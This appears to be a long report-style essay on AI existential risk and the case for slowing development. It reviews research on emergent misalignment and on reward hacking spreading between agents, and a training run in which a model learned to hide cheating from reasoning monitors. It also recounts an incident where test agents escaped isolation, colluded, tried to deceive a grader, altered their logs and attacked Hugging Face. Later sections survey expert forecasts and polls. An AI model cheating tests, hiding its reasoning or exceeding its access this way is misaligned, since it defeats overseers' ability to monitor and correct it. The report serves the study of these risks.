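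Jan Betley and colleagues had found a similar effect earlier in 2025, which they called emergent misalignment. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave misaligned answers to about a fifth of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming. It sometimes recommended that AI enslave people. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was equally insecure in both cases, so the difference must have come from the apparent reason for writing it.

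Yudkowsky and Soares can point out that training on one narrow behavior changed others that the researchers had not targeted. Amodei can reply that a small change to the training removed most of the problem. Both points are fair, but the researchers found their remedies only after seeing and measuring the problem. A developer who had not tested for sabotage would not have known about it.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

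Companies increasingly run models as agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision and often work in large groups. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) examined whether one agent's cheating leads others to cheat. In 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, Vaid set programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty and rejected correct code. The instructions forbade writing code merely to pass this test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

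When agents running one of OpenAI's models worked alone, 7% of them cheated. Vaid then put agents into teams and let them read a record of one another's work. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. When an AI reviewer read the code, it approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but about a third of the agents that saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

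Agents could start cheating without seeing a bad example. Vaid traced many of these first cheats to one sentence in the instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. With this sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated. Without it, only 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record did. A well-meaning manager could easily write such a sentence, since it only describes how the system works. Telling agents that the test was faulty cut copying from 86% to 44% in one OpenAI model, but only from 95% to 81% in another.

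Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbors. One agent in each network cheated in every round. The share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but stayed at 12% if honest agents posted warnings.

It is less clear how long the effect lasts. Within a single conversation, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat again on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents that had not. But most of the difference disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, and in the large networks none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem.

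Not every model copied the cheating. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cautions against reading too much into this result, because it was the only Anthropic model in the experiments and other researchers had found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than one of OpenAI's. Every task was also a programming problem with one faulty test, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. Cheating to pass a broken test is also much less serious than harming someone. Still, a company that had tested these agents only one at a time would have concluded that they rarely cheat.

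### Why models differ so much

In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison of how often different models cheat. It gives agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and averages the share of runs in which they cheat. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

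| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Three of the strongest public models have the lowest cheating rates in the table, and the rates for Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%. If cheating were an unavoidable result of training capable models, the strongest ones should cheat about as much as the others, or more. Something that developers do or fail to do must therefore make a large difference, as Amodei's side of the argument predicts. This counts against treating the danger as a fixed chance that developers can't change.

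The order at the top means less than it seems to, because a single scenario could change it. A model that cheated in only one of the 25 scenarios would score 0.8% if it cheated in a fifth of its runs there and 4% if it cheated in all of them. But a model has to cheat in at least 16 scenarios to score 62.8%, so no single scenario can explain the gap between the best and worst models.

The tracker doesn't show which choices produced the gap. The models differ in size, age and training data, and a model that recognizes a test might behave better during it than in real use. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them, but a model could still recognize that it is being tested. Even a low rate of cheating can matter when a company runs many agents. If 10,000 agents each had a 0.8% chance of cheating, about 80 would cheat, and Vaid's experiments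 suggest that others might copy them. The risk to the world also depends on the worst developers as well as the best.

The UK government's AI Security Institute also found that training matters, although its results were less encouraging. It gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic cybersecurity tasks, with rules about what they could attack. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). The rates ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to a Chinese news report, *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026). The institute had set up one task wrongly, so no model could complete it. One model kept trying and reached internet services outside the institute's systems, which set off a security alarm but did no damage. The institute concluded that cheating depends largely on developers'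 training techniques and not only on how capable a model is.

Developers' choices could matter a great deal, but developers are only beginning to learn how to predict their effects. Researchers at Google DeepMind expected the later stages of training, such as rewarding good outputs, to shape how safely the company's Gemini models behave, but found that most of this behavior seemed to come from pre-training and from training on selected examples. They don't claim that the same is true of other companies' models. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, because qualitative arguments still dominate the discussion.

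### A penalty that taught a model to keep quiet

Google learned about one such effect by accident. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it, or have another model read it, to catch misbehavior. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any product, that included a penalty for taking shortcuts. Google had mistakenly applied the penalty to this written reasoning.

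Words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of cheating in its solutions increased by 26%. Someone who tracked only the words would have thought the penalty was working. The share of cheats the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the 26% reflects the actual number of cheats, then for every 100 cheats at the start of training there were about 126 at the end, and the number it didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46.

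Google also looked at a comparable run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning. The model mentioned its cheating about as often at the end of that run as at the beginning, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence. One small run is not enough to estimate how large the effect would be in a frontier model. Still, the developers wanted less cheating, and the model instead cheated more, in a form that was harder to detect.

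Keeping graders away from the reasoning, which is Google's policy, may not be enough to solve this. Vaid cites a 2026 study in which models learned to conceal cheating even though only their final actions were penalized. Developers may also lack a test for the ability that matters. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro can control what it writes in its reasoning better than any current model. Nobody knew this when the model came out, because the test that measures it didn't exist.

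*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google's finished model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to, although in rare cases the model tried to game its grading during training.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious known accident happened at OpenAI in July 2026, and it helped change Amodei's mind about slowing down. OpenAI was testing how well several models could break into software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone and without internet access. Some of them found a way to communicate, got online and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

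OpenAI invited three outside researchers to investigate, two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had used an unauthorized message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files there in less than a week. About 700 of them joined the attack. Most were running a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and about 5% were running GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already a public product.

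Many of the test's tasks were impossible. Agents that were stuck on one asked others for help, and within hours they had a way to produce the answer to any task without solving it. OpenAI's grader would have accepted these answers, but the agents had read a paper about the test and wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they got the answer. They spent the following days trying to deceive this check. They attacked Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how the scoring worked.

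The agents' written reasoning shows that many of them knew the attack was outside their task. A few refused to take part. One agent asked the group whether it could email the owner of a dataset to request access, but dropped the idea after a second agent objected on ethical grounds. Such concerns rarely changed what agents did. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined it. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Agents almost never considered telling a human. This closely resembles Vaid's experiments, in which agents that had clear rules broke them after seeing others do so.

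OpenAI had not intended any of this, but its training had probably encouraged it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an earlier task in which an agent copied the solution from a place that was supposed to be off limits. The grader rewarded the agent, which made the behavior more likely. Similar cheating became more common during training, as did serious cases of unauthorized communication. OpenAI had also trained its models to persist with hard problems and, in some settings, to work with other agents, both of which customers want. In July, agents persisted with impossible tasks and cooperated with agents they were never meant to interact with.

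### A warning, or a contained failure

The incident can be read as an early case of losing control, and OpenAI itself calls it a "warning shot". Nobody told the agents to attack a company, yet they divided up the work, shared what they learned and kept going for days. They also sought access and passwords they had no clear plan to use, because these might be useful to the group. Their goal was only to pass a test, but as theory predicts, they went after resources that would help with almost any goal.

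OpenAI was also slow to notice. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. One of its teams had seen an agent using a message board in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp what this meant. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) notes that OpenAI learned its agents were responsible only about a week after the breach. By then, Hugging Face had already shut them out and announced that someone had attacked it.

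The incident can also be read as an unusual failure that did little damage and that ordinary precautions would have prevented. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* calls it "an outlier scenario" that combined impossible tasks, very long working times and messages between agents. The company had turned off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. In preliminary experiments after the incident, agents were over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task when run with the software and instructions that OpenAI uses in its products. OpenAI also says its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. By its account, the agents took limited private data from Hugging Face, and no OpenAI customer data was affected.

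The agents' motives were also less sinister than the attack might suggest. Some tried to alter the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the agents whose records the investigators reviewed succeeded in places, but these were small trials. In a shorter summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) writes that agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people and were instead trying to fool an automatic grader. None of the evidence shows an agent pursuing power or resisting human control for its own sake.

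The second reading is convincing about how OpenAI could have prevented this attack, but less so as general reassurance. OpenAI says its monitors would have worked, but it improved them after studying the incident, when it knew what to look for. The monitors also depend on models continuing to write candidly about what they are doing, and Google's accident shows that developers can undermine this candor unintentionally. The incident also looks less like an "outlier" now that the industry has found similar episodes involving models from Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot.

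The first reading is also open to the objection that a failure caused by a company leaving its safeguards off shows carelessness, which calls for stricter testing rules rather than a halt. OpenAI has since adopted such rules, after pausing some of its training. The rules are more reassuring if a better-run company would have avoided the problem. OpenAI already had monitors that could have flagged it, but hadn't extended them to these tests because it didn't expect to need them there.

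### How far to trust the investigation

The investigators had only six days at OpenAI. The company set the dates they could examine, and they looked almost entirely at the week of July 7 to 13, so they did not study how the behavior arose in training, whether the safeguards were adequate or what the agents did to OpenAI's own systems afterward. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, but the investigators say the report notes every cut that mattered to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also acknowledge that a wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced some of their decisions about the report.

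The most serious problem for Wijk and colleagues was that they could not read all of their roughly 1,300 records of agents' work, most of which were extremely long. They therefore gave much of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. These agents made mistakes that the investigators took some time to notice. They also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about, which could have made its deception seem more innocent or the group's teamwork more impressive. The investigators saw no sign that the model had lied to them, but they are not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

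An AI classified the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour, and judged that 97 of them wanted information about the scorer or access to it. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications carefully. The approximate number of agents and the order of events are more reliable, because the investigators could compare messages and records from different agents. OpenAI's account agrees with the outline but isn't fully independent confirmation, because it drew partly on the outside investigators' work.

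### Systems far more capable than people

All of these studies are about models that people can still catch cheating. Researchers knew that Vaid's agents had cheated because they could read the code and recognize a forbidden solution. They knew what OpenAI's agents were trying to do largely because the agents wrote it down. A system far more capable than people might cheat in ways that no reviewer could recognize, and its record would then look the same as an honest system's.

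Developers have so far had two kinds of reason to trust their models, and one of them weakens as models become more capable. In a 2025 report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work, Anthropic argued partly that the models were not very good at deception on complex tasks, and partly that they had no consistent dangerous goals. It admitted it was not highly confident that its tests had revealed the models' full ability to deceive. The first argument can't apply to a system that is better at deception than its testers are at detecting it. Developers would then have to rely on the second, and a skilled deceiver could make the evidence for it look better than it is.

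More tests of today's models also can't settle whether good behavior would last once a system had a real chance to take control. Nor does cheating by today's agents show that a superintelligence would want to seize power. Today's models may misbehave partly because they understand their instructions poorly or because their training tasks are full of mistakes, and developers might fix both long before superintelligence. The low rates that Gray Swan found in some of the newest models are consistent with this.

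Developers would provide better evidence if they predicted, before training each new model, how often it would cheat or break out of its limits, and were right for several generations. That record would show that they understood what their methods produce. By contrast, in July OpenAI needed help from the company its agents had attacked to work out what the agents had done, even though it had built them, written their tasks and chosen their safeguards.

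## What experts, AI company staff and the public say

No test of today's models can measure the chance that superintelligence would end in disaster, so the probabilities in this debate come mostly from asking people, and their answers differ widely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of 10–20% from Geoffrey Hinton and below 0.01% from Yann LeCun, who shared computing's highest award for their work on neural networks. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy says 99.9%.

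### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys can show whether famous people's views are typical of their field. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the best-known one, from October 2023. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published in six leading journals and conferences, and 2,778 of them (about 15%) took part.

Most of them were not pessimists. Some 68% thought that good outcomes from AI better than people at every task were more likely than bad ones. But 48% of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Everyone answered the last question in this table and one of the other three, chosen at random:

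| What respondents estimated | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| The chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| The same, because people can't control advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |
| The chance that the long-run effect of such AI is "extremely bad", for example extinction | 5% | 9% |

The means are higher than the medians because a minority gave very high estimates. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave the bad outcome at least a 10% chance. The 51% must come from the question about control, since only that question had a median of 10%. Yet losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction through loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general. Random groups of this size should also have similar views. The question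 about control probably drew higher answers because it describes how the disaster would happen, which makes the disaster easier to imagine.

The last question had the opposite effect. Respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, so they had to think about the good ones too. People who are unsure also tend to pick round numbers such as 5% or 10%, and a small change in emphasis can move many of them across a 10% threshold. This makes the share above that threshold much less stable than the median.

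Critics have also questioned who answered the survey. A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that many unworried researchers had never opened it. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined to take part after reading the questions. He thought they were written from the point of view of people who expect doom, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

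Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and that 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Respondents who had thought little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. This is good evidence that researchers already deeply worried about AI did not produce the result, though it can't show what the 85% who didn't respond think. But even if all of them consider the danger negligible, well over a thousand published researchers put it at 5% or more.

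The numbers can be much higher in self-selected groups. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk gave an average of 50.5% beforehand.

The 2023 survey is out of date, because its respondents had not seen most of the systems described in this report. AI Impacts repeated it in 2024 but had not published the results as of October 2025. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a smaller survey of 111 experts, found that 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, one of the main theoretical reasons to expect AI to seek power. The least worried experts knew the least about such ideas. This may be because learning the arguments makes people worry, or because people who already worry are more likely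 to read them.

### Specialists and superforecasters

AI researchers know a lot about AI but aren't necessarily good at forecasting. "Superforecasters" are people with excellent records at predicting events a year or two ahead. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, ran a four-month tournament for 169 superforecasters and specialists, with bonuses for persuading others. The median specialist put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%, according to the Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. For extinction caused by AI, specialists in AI gave about 3% and superforecasters 0.38%.

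*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that months of argument between specialists and superforecasters did not materially change either side's views. Who took part may explain some of the gap between them. About 42% of the specialists had been to a meeting of the effective altruism movement, whose members have long worried about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Half of the specialists also dropped out. People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear war too, so some of the disagreement may be about how fragile civilization is rather than about AI.

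In spring 2023 the Institute tried a more intensive approach with fewer people, recruiting 11 "concerned" participants and 11 "skeptics" for eight weeks of reading and discussion. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The debate contributed little even to these small changes. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates did so because policymakers had begun to pay attention to AI.

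The two groups understood each other's arguments well enough to summarize them. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would exceed people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. But the concerned group expected that around 2045 AI would displace people as the main force shaping the future, while the skeptics expected this around 2450. The skeptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived.

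The project's definition of existential catastrophe also widened the gap. It covered only extinction or a collapse that left fewer than a million people, or a tiny economy, for a million years. It excluded a future in which billions of people lived comfortably but had permanently lost control to AI, which most of the AI Impacts questions would count. When the Institute asked about a wider set of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, the skeptics put the probability at 30% and the concerned group at 40%.

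Skeptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous behavior would persuade them more than theory would. One of the best questions the groups found was whether evaluators would discover that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown, but participants expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between them. OpenAI's runaway agents demonstrated roughly this kind of behavior in July 2026, but they were trying to pass a test rather than avoid shutdown, so each side could cite the incident as support for its view.

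### How well these groups have predicted AI

The tournament also included short-term questions, and 38 of them now have answers. Both groups underestimated AI. It reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%. Across four such measures of AI progress, the average probability given to what actually happened was 9.7% for superforecasters and 24.6% for specialists, according to *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

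Across all 38 questions, which also covered topics such as climate technology, the Institute found that the two groups were about equally accurate. People who forecast well held no particular view of the long-term danger. Predicting a test score is also a different skill from predicting whether a machine that gets that score will turn on its makers, so the specialists' better forecasts of AI progress do not show that they are more likely to be right about extinction. The errors about AI do undermine one argument for a low estimate of the risk, that dangerous AI is too far off to matter this century.

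Later forecasts have also underestimated AI progress. In 2025 the Institute started a panel of several hundred experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to one of them, Live Science reported. That forecast is consistent with early success, but few people who gave it can have expected a solution within a year or so.

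The panel's estimates of danger are more useful for judging a slowdown, because the Institute asked for them under different rates of progress. In May and June 2026, experts estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI would directly cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a median of 2% if AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, and 10% if it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks. In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves society less time to adapt.

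The fivefold difference is some support for slowing down, but it isn't an estimate of what a halt would achieve. If progress is slow because the technology proves difficult, nobody could easily build the dangerous version. Under a halt, anyone who broke the rules could still build it.

### What agreement can establish

A median estimate of 5% summarizes what researchers believe, but it doesn't measure the risk itself. Weather forecasters improve because they find out every day whether they were right. Nobody has had such feedback about superintelligence, and it would be impossible to get about extinction. Researchers may also agree because they have read the same papers, in which case a thousand similar answers contain much less information than they seem to.

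The surveys still matter because they refute the old claim that nobody who worked on AI took the danger seriously. They also make it hard to defend a policy that treats the chance of disaster as zero. An engineer who wants to open a bridge has to answer colleagues who think it might fall, even if those colleagues can't say how likely a collapse is.

The disagreement affects whether a delay is justified. In the simple calculation of the harm from waiting, a year's delay had to lower the risk by 0.75 percentage points to be worthwhile. The skeptics put the total risk at 0.12%, too low to justify a delay, while the concerned group's estimate of 20% could justify a long one. Many of the skeptics did not conclude that delay was unjustified. One thought that even a 1% chance of losing most of humanity was "too damn high" and should get the same policy response as a 25% chance.

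### When AI might do its own research

Forecasts of timing also depend heavily on how the question is worded. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, the combined forecast reached 50% in 2047, 13 years earlier than in their 2022 survey. When they asked about every *occupation*, it reached 50% in 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, and nobody knows why the forecast for them is 69 years later.

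Forecasts can also be reported misleadingly. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that experts saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey* (2025) points out that the panelists had instead estimated what share of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description in 2030. A panelist who was certain that progress would be moderate might still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid.

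In spring 2026 the panel's experts thought AGI was 80% likely to arrive this century, and their median forecast, assuming it did, was 2050. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI strictly, as a commercial system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals at nearly every task that doesn't require a body, at no more than five times the cost.

The AI Futures Project expects something similar far sooner than the panel does. On November 10, 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They define it roughly as AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the world's best researchers and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before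 2028. These definitions differ from the panel's, but not enough to explain a gap of more than twenty years between the forecasts.

Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI now makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Their main evidence is an investigation by METR, which spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. METR combined many test results into one score and found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Eighty percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, which fits the estimate of 1.7.

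Both inputs are uncertain. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口：超级AI研究员可能明年就来* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that other reasonable assumptions about how hard the tests are give figures from 1.1 to 2.9 instead of 1.9. At 1.1, the same calculation would put AI's contribution at less than a tenth. METR judged that changes in training compute could not explain the speedup, but the public version of its report omits the detailed evidence. Most of the tests also have clear goals and answers that a computer can check, whereas much of research is deciding what is worth trying.

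Lifland and colleagues used several methods, and most point to 2027 or the first half of 2028. The methods share much of their data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. One extends a trend in how much work Anthropic's staff think AI saves them, and another extends Anthropic's figures for how much of its research it has automated. The group published quickly and warned that there might be errors.

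The group's own forecasting record is mixed. Its scenario *AI 2027* at first predicted faster progress than occurred. Progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure that Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) later revised to 75% in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. More recently, its forecasts have been too slow. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the group's timelines only slightly. Even its most aggressive model at that time gave less than a 4% chance to the acceleration that METR's figures implied three months later. After changing this much in three months, the forecast could change again in either direction.

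Anthropic has published a more direct measure of AI's role, estimating that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The company's own models produced the ratings, and people still supervised the work. The 26% figure also doesn't measure how much faster research became. If Claude did 26% of the necessary work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go about 35% faster. The real effect could be smaller if people spent the saved time checking Claude's work, or larger if Claude also tried things nobody would otherwise have had time for.

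Other well-informed people expect AGI to take longer. In a November 2026 debate hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as his median date for full automation, with about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029. The difference matters for a halt, because a treaty that took three years to negotiate would arrive with plenty of time to spare on Erdil's median estimate, but after AI had taken over AI research on the AI Futures Project's.

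### What AI company staff say

In July 2026, more than a thousand AI company employees, who see models before anyone else does, signed a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. They said competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support work with other countries on the technology and institutions needed to deliberately slow automated AI research.

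The letter's signatories asked for the ability to slow down in case it becomes necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The letter gave no probability of disaster, so someone who thought the danger small but worth guarding against could sign it. Some signatories went further in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race".

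The letter had 1,324 signatories by early August, according to Willison (2026). Unusually, they include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Anthropic's chief executive and several of its founders, and senior staff at Google. So insiders who understand the technology share outsiders' worry about it.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8. In a post viewed more than 115 million times, he said that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of caring too much about beating each other, PBS reported in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

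People often dismiss such warnings as marketing, since a technology that could end the world must be worth a lot of money. This objection is less convincing in Coxon's case. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, although he still owned shares in OpenAI, as he told Axios in *Scoop* (2026). He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but he objected to what the pressure to race would lead to. His forecast may still be wrong even if he is sincere, and he had been at the company for only four months.

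Coxon's claim about his colleagues has some confirmation. Evan Hubinger, who still leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within the next decade, according to SiliconANGLE. That estimate runs to 2036, well past the end of this decade, the date Coxon gave. It is also only one person's estimate, and Hubinger's job is to look for ways that AI might go wrong.

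Axios reported on November 24 that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest internal models, which have been hard to control in tests. Some think the problem is fixable, and others think training should stop. This is potentially the most important testimony of all because it concerns systems that outsiders can't examine, but that also means outsiders can't check it. It is also unclear how many employees hold this view, since "many" could mean a majority or a few dozen.

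People who think AI will never be powerful are unlikely to join AI companies, and those who think building it is indefensible tend to refuse jobs there or leave. Those who remain mostly believe that the technology is both powerful and worth building. Their salaries and shares give them reasons to believe it is worth building, so their warnings deserve more weight than their reassurances.

### What the public wants

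AI experts have no special right to decide how much danger everyone else should accept. The Statement on Superintelligence makes public support one of its two conditions for developing superintelligence, and polls suggest that this support doesn't exist now. The Future of Life Institute, which published the Statement, surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025 and found that 64% thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. Only 5% supported fast development without regulation. In Britain, a January 2025 YouGov poll for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, found that 60% favored outlawing AI smarter than people.

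Campaigners paid for both polls, and the wording favours their position. Few people would say they want a company to build something before it is safe, and "proven safe" can mean anything from a few more tests to a standard no technology could meet. The American figure also combines people who want a permanent ban with people who would accept superintelligence under the right conditions. Neither result shows how people would answer if the question mentioned slower medical progress or the chance that China would carry on.

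The Forecasting Research Institute, which isn't campaigning for a ban, asked its panelists about AI's effects but not whether they supported one. Only 42% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters. Yet the public gave a 35% chance that AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage by 2050, while experts gave 62%. Fear of catastrophe therefore probably doesn't explain most of the public's dislike of AI. Two thirds of the public expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, and 39% expected it to make them worse at difficult decisions.

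Members of the public give even less consistent probabilities than researchers do. In a survey connected with the 2022 tournament, people who gave the risk of extinction as odds, such as 1 in 1,000, produced estimates about a million times lower than people who gave percentages. The public's estimates of extinction risk therefore mostly reflect the format of the question. It is easier to ask people whether they want companies to build superintelligence, because they can answer without putting a number on the danger.

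## What past attempts to restrain a technology show

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) argues that a technology's value does not make it unstoppable, because people hold back valuable technologies all the time. The American drug regulator banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing about 500,000 people a year. Neglect can have the same effect as a ban. Alexander Fleming noticed mold's effect on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, at a time when bacterial illnesses killed some 300,000 Americans a year. Grace concludes that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than most people think.

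The opposite view is that people have little choice. Cosmos Institute quotes and disputes a strong version, which holds that "the future course of civilization has already been fixed" by physical limits and economic incentives. Reuters' *AI is too big to slow in a geopolitical race* (2026) reports a version specific to AI, which holds that if AI is powerful enough to end humanity, it may already be too powerful to slow down.

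Clancy outlines evidence for and against the idea that any possible invention will eventually be made. Inventors have explored only part of what is possible, and they often stick with whatever got an early lead, so chance plays a large role. But useful inventions may be few, and inventors may be able to reach each of them by many routes. A halt of ten or twenty years only requires that the technology can be delayed, and delays can be very long. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas points out in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that people had been weaving for five thousand years before the flying shuttle appeared in 1733.

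### Technologies that people had reasons to pursue

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could have gained a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, also by AI Impacts, gives rough values for the three cases the group has investigated. Geoengineering, or artificially cooling the planet, could be worth $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. Each year, countries that avoid nuclear power give up $1–10 billion and lose 1,000 to 10,000 lives. The world may have lost $1–10 trillion and 100,000 to a million lives during the COVID-19 pandemic by not running trials that deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers.

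Much of the past restraint came from regulators and social norms. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* points out that regulators take the blame if they approve something that goes wrong, but get little credit if it goes well. Restraint can also reinforce itself. Because of opposition to nuclear plants, engineers built fewer of them and missed the practice that would have made them cheaper. Critics opposed geoengineering experiments partly because nobody had shown the technology to be safe, but showing this required experiments. Norms can also collapse quickly. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research, the number of papers on it grew more than twentyfold in two years.

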